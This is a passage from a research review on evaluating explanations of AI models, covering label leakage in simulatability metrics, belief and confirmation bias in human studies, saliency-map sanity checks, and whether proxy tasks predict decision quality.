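Here *x* is the input, *ê* is the explanation and *ŷ* is the task model's output. The leakage indicator *k* is 1 for a leaking item and 0 otherwise, and *n* is the number of items in the group. Each bracket equals 1 if T5 correctly predicts the output from the information after the bar, and 0 otherwise.

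Suppose explanations leak the answer on 80 of 100 items and raise accuracy on those items by 35 points, but lower accuracy by 10 points on the other 20. The raw gain is 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 10 = 26 points. The adjusted gain, which weights the two groups equally, is (35 − 10) / 2 = 12.5 points.

The adjustment can change which explanations look best. On the commonsense questions, T5 predicted 92.3% of one model's answers when given that model's rationales, and 90.1% of human answers when given human-written explanations. After the adjustment, the model's rationales scored −1.3 points (margin of error 4.0) and the human explanations scored 14.7 (margin of error 3.8). The two accuracies have different starting points because T5 was predicting a model in one case and people in the other, but a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the model's rationales were about as good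 as the human explanations.

The score depends heavily on how accurately T5 identifies leaking items. To check its accuracy, three of the researchers did the same task by hand for 600 items. They could guess the output from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as non-leaking. T5 also classes some non-leaking explanations as leaking, because a lucky guess counts as a leak. With three possible answers, random guessing would label a third of uninformative explanations as leaking. These errors matter because the non-leaking group is often small but always supplies half of the score.

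### Does averaging remove the leak?

Pruthi and colleagues object that it is unclear how averaging solves the problem. The score still includes the gain from leaking items, with a weight of one half. In the example above, the explanations lowered accuracy across the 20 items that didn't leak, but the adjusted gain was still positive because of the items that did.

The score is also undefined if every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is empty. If all but one leak, that one item determines half the result. Suppose 99 of 100 explanations name the output and raise accuracy by 35 points. The adjusted gain is 17.5 points if the last explanation makes no difference, but 67.5 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one.

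A simple improvement would be to report the gains on leaking and non-leaking items separately. But when most explanations leak, as human-written ones do, there would be very few non-leaking items to examine.

### Testing a student without the explanations

Pruthi and colleagues propose taking the explanations away before the test. They compare the problem to that of a university applicant who wants to predict an admissions committee's decisions. The applicant studies past applications and their outcomes, perhaps with the committee's reasons attached. The reasons are useful if they help the applicant predict decisions on new applications. A note such as "We received far too many applications" reveals that the committee rejected someone but doesn't help the applicant predict the next decision.

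In their experiments, the committee is a teacher model and the applicant is a student model. One copy of the student learns from inputs and the teacher's outputs. Another copy also gets the teacher's explanations. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs, without explanations. The value of the explanations is

$$\text{gain}=A(f_{S,\hat E},f_T)-A(f_{S,\hat D},f_T)$$

where *A* is the share of new inputs on which student and teacher agree, *f* with subscript *T* is the teacher, and the other two are the student trained with explanations (*Ê*) and without them (*D̂*). An explanation that listed all of the teacher's internal weights would let a student copy it perfectly, so the researchers allowed only formats that a person could read.

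The researchers first checked that students could learn from good explanations, using film reviews in which people had highlighted the passages that supported their verdict. The highlights raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 training reviews, and from 81.1% to 84.0% with 1,200. When the researchers randomly removed highlighting, accuracy fell as they removed more, with a correlation of −0.72.

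They then compared seven feature attribution methods. The teacher was BERT, which classified film reviews with 93.5% accuracy, and each method highlighted the 10% of words it scored as most important. Some students learned to focus on the highlighted words, and others also had to predict which words the explanation would highlight. For comparison, the researchers trained students with random highlighting and with a trivial code, which marked the first 10% of the words in positive reviews and the next 10% in negative ones. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of new reviews on which the student matched the teacher. The BERT student learned to focus on the highlights, while the BiLSTM, an older and weaker kind of network, learned to predict them.

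| Highlighting in training | BERT, 1,000 reviews | BERT, 2,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 4,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 92.4 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Trivial code | 82.8 | 88.3 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

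Attention, which highlights the words the teacher's internal weights favoured, did best overall. LIME made almost no difference to the BERT student. The trivial code would get a perfect score in a test that left the explanations visible, but here it made the BERT student considerably worse.

With 4,000 reviews, the BiLSTM did about 6 points better with the trivial code than with no highlighting, and about 5 points better with random words highlighted. This is an exception to Pruthi and colleagues' conclusion that trivial explanations do not beat the control. Neither kind of highlighting contains information about the teacher's reasons, so part of the gain from the real methods in this setting probably came from having a second training task. Random highlighting is therefore a better baseline here than no highlighting.

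The researchers also tried the test on people. They gave each of 30 online workers 40 film reviews with explanations and another 20 for the test. The model had got half of the reviews wrong. Average accuracy was 69% for workers who had trained with attention highlights, 68% with LIME and 75% with random words. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the ranking of methods has been shown for student models but not for human readers.

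### Measuring what a rationale adds

Withholding the explanation works for highlighting because a student can learn which kinds of words matter. It is less suitable for rationales, which are often specific to one question. Two later measures therefore leave the rationale visible and are designed to subtract the part that only restates the answer.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, start from what they call a vacuous rationale. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". It supports the answer but gives no reason for it. The researchers train one evaluator model to predict the answer from the vacuous rationale and another to predict it from the vacuous and real rationales together. For an answer *y*, a rationale *r* and a vacuous rationale *b*, the score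 is

$$\text{REV}=\log g(y\mid r,b)-\log g'(y\mid b)$$

where *g* and *g′* are the probabilities that the two evaluators give to the answer. If the real rationale raises that probability from 0.6 to 0.9, REV is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. A score of zero means that the rationale added nothing, and a negative score means that it pointed away from the answer.

On one set of commonsense questions, the leakage-adjusted score and another older measure both gave vacuous rationales high scores, while REV gave them low ones. Chen and colleagues also asked online workers to judge rationales from four sources for 230 questions. Unlike the older measures, REV ranked the sources in the same order as the workers did. However, REV can give a high score to a good argument for a wrong answer, and it does not measure whether the rationale is true.

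*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found a more basic problem. The vacuous rationale already contains the answer, so the first evaluator may have little left to learn. In one test, a rationale that only repeated the question got a very high REV score.

RORA tries to remove the leak from the rationale itself, in three steps:

1. A very simple model learns to guess the answer from the rationale alone. It is too weak to follow an argument, so the words that it relies on are probably leaks.
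2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, and leaves the rest of the rationale mostly unchanged.
3. An evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them.

The final score is the average of

$$\log p_\Phi(y\mid x,r)-\log p_\Theta(y\mid x)$$

where the first term comes from this evaluator and the second from one that sees only the question *x*.

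Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human rationale listed facts, such as that people can ride horses. The researchers added "The answer is True" to it, and also scored that sentence alone. A good measure should rate the first two rows of this table about equally and well above the other two. Each column uses a different scale, so scores can be compared only within a column.

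| Rationale | Leakage-adjusted score | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Facts and the answer | Undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer reworded as a statement | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | Undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Only RORA gives the right pattern. The leakage-adjusted score is undefined in two rows because every rationale leaked, as Pruthi and colleagues had warned. REV gives its highest score to the bare answer, although it did much better on multiple-choice questions, where it scored the bare answer close to zero.

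RORA's scores for individual rationales also correlated better with workers' scores (0.36) than REV's did (0.05). But the instructions told workers to score how much a rationale added beyond restating the question and answer, which is what RORA was built to measure. Both sets of scores also measured support for the answer given in the dataset. A high score shows that a rationale contains relevant information, but not that the information helps anyone predict the task model or that the rationale is faithful to the model.

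### Feature attributions can leak too

A highlight can give away the answer even if it doesn't include the answer or signal it through a code. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) showed in *Don't be fooled* that this can happen with SHAP, LIME and other widely used methods because they score features for one class at a time. A feature that counts against that class gets a low score, so it disappears when the display shows only the top few features.

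In one illustration, a model reads a discharge summary and gives the patient a 55% chance of returning to hospital. The summary includes the phrase "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies", the reader sees "chest pain", and the patient may appear to have an 80% chance of returning.

The leak is most serious when the method explains the true label, because the selection then depends on information that the model never had. Jethani and colleagues looked for a telltale sign, which is that the selected features predict the true label better than the complete record does:

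$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log F(y\mid x_{\text{top}})\bigr]>\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log F(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the true probability of the label *y*, *x* is the whole input and the subscript "top" marks the highlighted part. Removing information cannot improve the best possible prediction on average, so any excess must come from the way the method chose the features. The researchers tested the seven methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries, and many exceeded the limit on all three. They had to estimate the probabilities with another model, so some of the excess could be estimation error. Methods that provably cannot leak in this way exceeded the limit by much less, which suggests that most of the excess was leakage.

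Explaining the model's predicted class instead of the true label removes this leak on average, but the explanation can still make the prediction look more certain than it is. For example, a doctor who reads only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes might miss the evidence against the prediction, even though every highlighted word supports it.

Jethani and colleagues propose scoring features by how well they preserve the probabilities of all classes. These methods did better on average for the heart recordings and retinal photographs, but slightly worse for the discharge summaries. All these tests used models in place of readers, so they do not show how often such highlights mislead people.

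### Should participants see explanations during the test?

Hase and Bansal prevented leakage in their forward test by giving participants no explanations for the test items. González and colleagues argue that this makes the task too hard. Participants have to work out from a few examples how the model behaves, remember it and apply it to new cases. If they cannot, they fall back on what they already believe. The test also differs from the training, where explanations were available. González and colleagues prefer to show explanations during the test and limit their length. In their own study, they highlighted only ten words or word fragments.

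They are probably right about the difficulty. The BERT student had 1,000 reviews to learn from, while the human participants had 40, yet the best method improved the student by only 2.4 points and LIME did not improve it at all. Assuming accuracy of about 70% and independent answers, a study would need over 5,000 test answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.4-point improvement in people. Pruthi and colleagues had about 200 per group. Finding no significant difference in a test that small is weak evidence that an explanation is useless.

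Limiting a highlight to ten words does not stop it from giving away the answer, because answers in reading-comprehension tests are often only a few words long. González and colleagues also chose the words that most influenced where the model's answer began and ended, and these are likely to include the answer itself.

When the model got half of the items wrong, participants who fall back on their own opinions score about 50%, with or without explanations. Withholding explanations can therefore hide a real benefit, but prior beliefs are unlikely to create a false one. Leaving explanations in view can make a worthless one look excellent, which is usually the worse error for someone deciding whether to rely on an explanation method.

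Whether it matters that training and test differ depends on what the explanation is for. An auditor who studies some explained decisions to learn how a model will treat future applicants is in much the same position as a participant in the withheld test. A loan officer will see every recommendation along with its explanation, so she has no need to predict it. A decision task would suit her better than either version of the prediction test.

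Recent studies of language models mostly use a compromise. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the predictor sees the original question and the model's answer, both with and without the explanation, and predicts the answer to a changed question. Hong and Roth used a similar design with people. An explanation that restates the original answer adds nothing, because the predictor already has that answer. The explanation also stays in view, so nobody has to memorise it. This design deals with both of González and colleagues' objections, but it tests only whether an explanation helps with closely related questions.

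Another approach is to detect leaks and exclude them. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives one model part of another model's reasoning and measures how much it helps, then recalculates the result without the cases where that part contained the answer. Even explicit answers were hard to detect. The detectors scored 0.82 for mathematics problems, 0.75 for science questions and 0.70 for law-school admission questions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed leaks and false alarms. Implied answers are presumably harder to find.

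Researchers can also test for this problem by adding a group whose explanation contains only the answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) recommends such a baseline, based on experiments in which AI models were the predictors. When the class names were hidden, an explanation that only named the class beat every real concept-based explanation tested. The same control would be easy to add to a human study. If participants who see only the answer do as well as those who see the full explanation, the study provides no evidence that the rest of the explanation helped.

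## How do people's existing beliefs distort the results?

Participants in a prediction test have to say what the model will answer, but most also have an opinion about the right answer. They may give the answer they think is right instead of predicting the model's, or approve of an explanation because it matches their own reasoning. Researchers may also read the patterns they expect into an explanation.

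Two biases from psychology can cause these errors. Belief bias is the tendency to judge a claim by whether it fits what one already believes, instead of by the evidence for it. Psychologists often study it with syllogisms. Participants read a short argument and say whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not it is true. González and colleagues give a pair of examples, which run roughly as follows:

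- All birds are animals. No animals can fly. Therefore, no birds can fly.
- All cats are animals. No animals can fly. Therefore, no cats can fly.

Both arguments have the same form, and both are valid even though one of the premises is false. People call the argument about birds invalid more often, because its conclusion contradicts what they know.

Confirmation bias leads people to look for evidence that supports what they already think, interpret unclear evidence as support, and remember supporting evidence better. An auditor who suspects that a lending model penalises self-employed people might study every explanation that mentions employment and skim the rest. She could do this even if she always judged correctly whether an argument was valid.

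### Predicting the right answer instead of the model's

González and colleagues tested whether belief bias can change which explanation method looks best. In their study, models answered questions about Wikipedia passages by selecting a few words from the passage. Participants read a question and its passage, marked the words they thought the model had selected, and then saw the model's actual answer.

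The good model was a version of BERT that got about 75% of the questions right. The poor model was another version of BERT, which the researchers had trained to select the first appearance in the passage of the question's last word. Asked "Who designed the tower?", it would answer "tower". It was right only about 15% of the time, so knowing the right answer was little help in predicting the model's answer.

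Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw ten highlighted words, chosen by one of two feature attribution methods. Plain gradients measure how much the model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Integrated gradients add up these measurements along a path from a blank input to the real one:

$$E(x)=(x-\bar{x})\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\bigl(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\bigr)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

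Here *x* is the real input, *x̄* is the blank input, and *S* is the model's score for its answer. Integrated gradients have theoretical advantages over plain gradients, so a researcher might expect them to be more useful.

The 123 participants were online workers, and each answered 35 questions. The researchers treated the first 15 as practice and based their main results on the other 20. The table shows how often participants' answers matched the model's answer and the right answer.

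| Model and explanation | Matched the model, last 20 | Matched the right answer, last 20 | Matched the model, all 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, no explanation | 45% | 46% | 53% |
| Good model, plain gradients | 79% | 81% | 82% |
| Good model, integrated gradients | 84% | 88% | 71% |
| Poor model, no explanation | 16% | 48% | 14% |
| Poor model, plain gradients | 69% | 6% | 64% |
| Poor model, integrated gradients | 58% | 22% | 34% |

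Without explanations, people facing the poor model gave its answer only 16% of the time and the right answer 48% of the time, even though they had seen the model's real answer after every question. Some may not have tried hard to find the pattern, but many were clearly still answering the questions for themselves.

With the good model, a correct prediction may show only that the participant understood the passage. The same problem arises in any test with unbalanced items, and it gets worse as models improve.

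In the last 20 questions, integrated gradients had a 5-point advantage over plain gradients on the good model and an 11-point disadvantage on the poor one. González and colleagues conclude that a study with only a good model could recommend the wrong method. This may be true, but their evidence is weak. They tested two models with three explanation conditions and two kinds of passage, so each of the 12 groups had about ten people. Even if every answer were independent, the 95% interval for the 5-point advantage would run from about −3 to +13 points. The 11-point disadvantage was statistically significant in their analysis, but they compared average accuracy per question, which does not account for the same few people answering many questions.

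The reversal also depends on leaving out the first 15 questions. Over all 35 questions, plain gradients did better on both models, by 82% to 71% on the good one and by 64% to 34% on the poor one. The researchers chose the cut-off after seeing that accuracy rose at around that point, though treating early questions as practice is reasonable. A simpler interpretation of the full results is that people need longer to learn to use integrated gradients.

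The group that saw the good model without explanations is also puzzling, because its members answered correctly only 46% of the time, while the official human score on an earlier version of the same dataset is 77% for exact matches. In a group of ten, a few careless people could account for much of the difference and make both explanation methods look more useful than they are. The highlighting may also have revealed the answer.

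### Approving explanations that match one's own reasoning

In a second experiment, González and colleagues asked 48 people to choose the better of two models by looking only at which words each model's explanation highlighted. One was always the good model. The other was either the poor model or a smaller version of BERT whose accuracy score was about 20 points below the good model's. Each person made 30 choices, and each group had 12 people.

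| Comparison | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Good model and poor model | 89% correct | 95% correct |
| Good model and middling model | 85% correct | 52% correct |

Guessing would give a score of 50%, so people who saw integrated gradients could not tell the good model from the middling one. The 33-point difference between the methods in the second row is probably too large to have been caused by a few unusual participants. A study that compared only the good and poor models would not have shown this difference.

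González and colleagues argue that the first comparison is easy because people can rely on their beliefs, while the second requires more careful thought. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy with plain gradients hardly fell. The participants' comments suggest another reason, as people seem to have compared the highlighted words with the ones they would have used themselves. About half of the comments on integrated gradients for the good and middling models were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. One participant criticised a model because the answer had to be a year and no years were highlighted.

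This is a sensible way to look for a bad model, but it tests how plausible an explanation is, not how faithful it is. González and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients may have been more faithful than plain gradients, in which case an engineer might have found the same highlighting useful.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, call this habit "explanation confirmation bias". People expect an explanation to look a certain way and approve of it if it does. The researchers noticed the habit in themselves while preparing their study. They were pleased when a method highlighted the words they would have chosen and frustrated when it did not. Judging an explanation by whether it fits one's own view is closer to what psychologists call belief bias than to confirmation bias.

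In one study, 136 people each read eight questions about short passages, along with answers that supposedly came from an AI, and judged whether each answer was correct. They did not know that four answers were right and four were wrong. Each person was in one of nine groups. Some saw highlighting chosen by a feature attribution method or by other people, some saw a written explanation from a person or from ChatGPT, and others saw simpler controls or no explanation.

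Every explanation supported the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. One question asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The correct answer was "Khagan", but the AI had said "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The words it highlighted included "posthumously declared", which fit the question well and could make the wrong answer look reasonable. ChatGPT's explanations could not be faithful to the task model, a version of BERT, because ChatGPT had no information about how BERT worked. The researchers had only told it to explain why each answer was correct.

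People judged 515 of the 544 right answers correctly (95%), but only 283 of the 544 wrong ones (52%). These totals include people who saw no explanation, so they do not show that explanations caused the mistakes. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups:

| Explanation | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| **Questions used for highlighting** | |
| None | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Only the answer highlighted | 86 of 120 (72%) |
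| Highlighted by people | 92 of 128 (72%) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 87 of 120 (73%) |
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 (81%) |
| **Questions used for written explanations** | |
| None | 87 of 120 (73%) |
| Sentence taken from the passage | 81 of 120 (68%) |
| Written by people | 92 of 120 (77%) |
| Written by ChatGPT | 81 of 120 (68%) |

Pafla and colleagues say that their study was too small to detect or rule out small effects. For example, participants who saw highlights made by other people did 7 points worse than those who saw no explanation. A rough calculation gives an interval for this difference from −18 to +3 points, which includes both serious harm and a slight benefit.

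The ratings showed clearer differences. Participants rated highlights made by people 1.2 points more helpful than those from integrated gradients on a five-point scale. They also rated the quality of the human highlights higher, but only when the AI's answer was right. Pafla and colleagues suggest that participants agreed about which words should be highlighted and rated explanations higher when they matched. But this is an interpretation, because the study did not ask participants which words they expected. Highlighting only the answer did about as well as human highlights, which suggests that participants may just have liked being shown where to look. Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking participants to mark the important words before seeing the explanation.

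People who trusted the AI more made worse judgements (a correlation of −0.38), and so did people who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). However, the study's design made this likely, because half of the AI's eight answers were wrong and it therefore helped to be suspicious. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, someone who accepted every answer would have scored 95%, and the correlation with trust might well have been reversed.

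### Learning more from explanations that agree with us

An explanation is most valuable when it corrects a mistaken belief. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tested whether people learn as much from explanations that contradict their beliefs as from those that agree with them.

Their first experiment was an investment game with 607 online participants. In each round, participants saw ten characteristics of a borrower, such as competitiveness, patience and agreeableness, and decided whether to lend. Those who lent doubled their money if the borrower repaid them and lost it otherwise. Participants first made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's predictions, and finally judged the original ten borrowers again without help. Half of the conditions added LIME explanations to the predictions, so comparing them with the other half shows what the explanations contributed.

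At first, participants gave agreeableness more weight than any other trait, but according to LIME it had almost no effect on the AI's predictions. Participants reduced its weight by 45% while they could see the explanations, then went back to their original weighting once the explanations were removed. LIME's explanations matched their existing beliefs that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay and patient ones more likely. The weight they gave to competitiveness rose by 149% and the weight they gave to patience by 59%, and these increases persisted after the explanations were removed.

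The explanations made decisions worse. In the final round, people who had seen them made the more profitable choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for people who had seen only predictions. Those who had seen explanations had become too reluctant to lend to very competitive borrowers.

The second experiment measured beliefs directly. Using sliders, 153 property professionals in Germany stated how much a balcony, the city and the local share of Green voters added to or subtracted from a flat's price per square metre, and rated their confidence. They then estimated the prices of eight other flats with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP explanations. Finally, they returned to the original flats and stated their beliefs again.

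People's beliefs changed by an average of €299 if they had seen explanations, and by about €165 if they had seen only predictions or had no help. To find out whether the change was even, the researchers treated each final belief as a mixture of the person's earlier belief and the explanation:

$$\text{final belief}=a\times\text{earlier belief}+(1-a)\times\text{explanation}$$

If existing beliefs don't distort learning, an explanation should influence people equally whether or not it agrees with those beliefs. The researchers counted an explanation as agreeing with an earlier belief if a feature raised the price according to both, or lowered it according to both. The table shows how much the final belief changed for each €100 of price effect in the explanation.

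| Earlier beliefs | Explanation disagreed | Explanation agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All | €30 | €47 |
| Held with low confidence | €34 | €45 |
| Held with high confidence | €15 | €45 |

The gap between agreement and disagreement was statistically significant overall and for confident beliefs, but not for unsure ones. Bauer and colleagues conclude that people showed confirmation bias, especially when they were confident. The evidence that the bias was stronger for confident beliefs is weaker than the evidence for the bias itself. The gap was €30 for confident beliefs and €11 for unsure ones, but a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that these two gaps do not differ significantly (*p* ≈ .11).

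Uneven learning can be reasonable. A property professional with good grounds for a belief may be right to trust an AI less when it contradicts that belief. This does not justify uneven learning in the investment game, where people had little relevant knowledge and explanations that agreed with their beliefs made their decisions worse.

Both experiments measured people's beliefs about borrowers or prices, and neither asked them to predict the AI's outputs. The results still matter for prediction tests, because participants in those tests also have to learn from explanations. If they mainly absorb what fits their existing beliefs, a study could find that an explanation works well for models that behave as expected and poorly for models with surprising faults.

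The new beliefs also carried over to a different market. The explanations covered flats in Frankfurt and Cologne, where the AI associated more Green voters with higher prices. The professionals who had seen them then gave lower estimates for a flat in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany, if few people there voted Green, and somewhat higher estimates if many did. This is another reason to be careful with within-participants designs.

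### When researchers see what they expect

Researchers who develop an explanation method often start by looking at its output. If the model labels a photograph as a bird and the heatmap highlights the bird, the method appears to work because the researcher already knows where the bird is and expects a good model to use that part of the image.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed testing heatmaps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. The weights store what the network has learned, so replacing them destroys this knowledge. If a heatmap looks the same afterwards, it can't be showing what the model learned. The researchers randomized an image classifier's weights in stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the heatmaps at every stage.

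Plain gradients changed substantially, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which produces cleaner images by discarding negative values during the calculation, barely changed even when all the weights were random. In a second test, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels, so it learned nothing useful about digits. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

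With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several stages of scrambling, but the signs of the scores changed, so parts that had counted for the model's answer could now count against it. The bird stayed visible partly because the formula multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and a blank image, so the shapes in the photograph can show through even if the gradients are random. Someone who looked only at which areas were bright could easily mistake the result for a good explanation.

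The researchers also showed that an edge detector, a standard tool that finds outlines in images without a model, produces pictures very similar to some heatmaps. They warn that a person who interprets these outlines as reasons for the model's answer risks confirmation bias. They did not test any observers, so the experiment shows that the pictures can mislead people but not how often they do.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) agreed with the basic idea but questioned some of the results. The photographs usually contained one central object. Even a random network may respond to that object, so the heatmaps before and after scrambling could look alike because there is nothing else to highlight. They built new images that each combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to identify the one from a particular group.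 Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for the random one. Their evidence is mostly example images, so readers again have to judge by eye.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the scrambling test should not be used to rank methods. A heatmap of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two random patterns have nothing in common. An accurate heatmap can also stay partly the same after scrambling. If the early layers of a network do not respond to the grass in a photograph, an accurate heatmap will leave out the grass whatever happens to the later layers. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the images and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation was more faithful than plain or integrated gradients, the opposite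 of the scrambling test's result.

The test is therefore better for raising doubts about a heatmap than for settling them. If the heatmap stays the same after scrambling, that needs an explanation, but it may be useless even if it changes.

Newer methods have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time, which did not correct for the number of comparisons, found activity that seemed related to the people's emotions. The paper collects evidence that many methods for explaining AI models also produce plausible results for random networks. These include sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that people can try to name. The title of another paper, *Automated Interpretability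 Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), suggests that automatic scores may not catch the problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running every method on a randomised network as well as the real one. Human studies could use the same control by showing one group of participants explanations of the task model and another group explanations of a randomised copy, presented in the same way. If both groups gave equally high ratings, the ratings would not be evidence that the explanations reveal anything the model learned.

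### Can better designs control for beliefs?

Including a poor model, as González and colleagues did, prevents participants from scoring well just by knowing the right answers. However, their poor model followed one very simple rule, and an explanation that helps people discover that rule may not help them find the subtler faults of a model that is usually right. Balancing the test items by whether the model was correct serves the same purpose without an artificially bad model, though neither control prevents label leakage.

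Misleading inputs can also help diagnose belief bias. González and colleagues used passages with an added sentence that tends to fool reading models but not people. When the good model read these passages, people who had seen plain gradients gave the right answer 60% of the time and the model's answer 49% of the time, compared with 35% and 52% for people who had seen integrated gradients. The two groups predicted the model almost equally well, but people with plain gradients seem to have relied more on their own reading. Each group again had only about ten people.

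González and colleagues also suggest reducing time pressure, because psychologists have found that people rely more on their beliefs when they have to hurry. Online workers have a reason to hurry even without a time limit, because they usually earn more per hour if they work faster. Paying for accuracy might help, but when Pafla and colleagues offered £0.50 to anyone who judged all eight answers correctly, participants still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. The study had no comparison group without a bonus, so we can't tell whether the bonus made any difference.

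The most thorough control is to invent a subject nobody has beliefs about. González and colleagues cite experiments by Lage and colleagues (2019) and others that asked participants to imagine worlds such as one where a system recommends recipes and medicines to aliens. The Alien Zoo, a game in which players choose food for imaginary creatures, takes the same approach. The artificial charts in Baer and colleagues' study also avoided existing beliefs, but without a story. In all these tasks, participants have to learn about the model from the information they are given.

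People may bring existing beliefs even to an unfamiliar task. Bauer and colleagues chose borrower characteristics that they expected people to have few opinions about, but participants still started with a strong preference for agreeable borrowers. Researchers should check that an invented topic is neutral, for example by asking a separate group to guess the model's outputs before seeing any examples.

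A more serious objection is that real users have knowledge and often need it to benefit from an explanation. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies, highlighting the snow was useful because the students knew that snow does not make an animal a wolf. If the study had used imaginary animals in imaginary landscapes, the students could have learned that the classifier relied on the background, but they would have had no reason to think this was a mistake. An invented subject would also have hidden the uneven learning that Bauer and colleagues found among property professionals.

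Whether this objection matters depends on what the study is testing. An invented topic is suitable for testing whether people can learn how a model behaves from an explanation, but not whether a loan officer will notice that a model rejected an applicant on bad grounds, because noticing that depends on what she knows about lending.

For studies with real subjects, the best alternative is to measure beliefs instead of trying to remove them. Researchers can ask participants what they expect before showing the explanation, as Bauer and colleagues did, and then report results separately for cases where the model agrees and disagrees with them. If an explanation improves predictions only when the model behaves as people expected, it is unlikely to help them discover the model's faults. This makes the study longer, and asking first may make people more attached to their answers. Researchers could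 measure that effect by including a group that is not asked in advance.

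## Do good ratings or good predictions mean better decisions?

Even a study that prevents label leakage and allows for people's beliefs may measure the wrong outcome. A bank that shows explanations to its loan officers wants them to make better decisions. Researchers often ask people to rate an explanation or predict the model's output instead, because both are easier to arrange than a realistic decision. These substitutes are useful only if explanations that do well on them also tend to improve decisions.

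In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared all three measures using the same two kinds of explanation. Participants looked at photographs of 24 plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. For half of the plates, the explanation was four photographs of other plates that the AI had classed as similar, and for the rest it was a list of the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Either kind could expose a mistake. For one plate of apples and beets, for example, the list included avocados and bacon.

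The first experiment used a proxy task, in which 183 online workers saw each plate's true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the second experiment, 102 workers judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

| Task and measure | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
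|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Correct when the explanation contained an error | 40% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
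| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred the similar plates, while people who made the decisions preferred the ingredient lists, even though they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the lists. The differences in trust were statistically significant in both experiments, and so was the 15-point difference in catching mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

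Neither explanation was better for decisions overall. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and people decide correctly with probability *r* when it is right and *w* when it is wrong, their overall accuracy is

$$ar+(1-a)w$$

With *a* = 0.75, this gives 74% for similar plates and 73% for ingredient lists. If *r* and *w* stayed the same, similar plates would lead to more correct decisions if the AI were less than about 83% accurate, and ingredient lists would if it were more accurate. This is only an illustration, because the 3-point difference when the AI was right was not significant and people might behave differently with a better AI. But a study that reports only overall accuracy could easily miss a difference in how often people decide correctly when the AI is wrong, which matters most to someone worried about overreliance.

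### How much does this experiment prove?

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that neither proxy tasks nor ratings reliably predict how well people will decide. Their evidence against prediction scores is weaker than their evidence against ratings. People were equally accurate with the two explanations in the prediction task, and nearly so in the decision task. The two tasks gave different results only when the AI was wrong, and each person saw just three such cases with each explanation.

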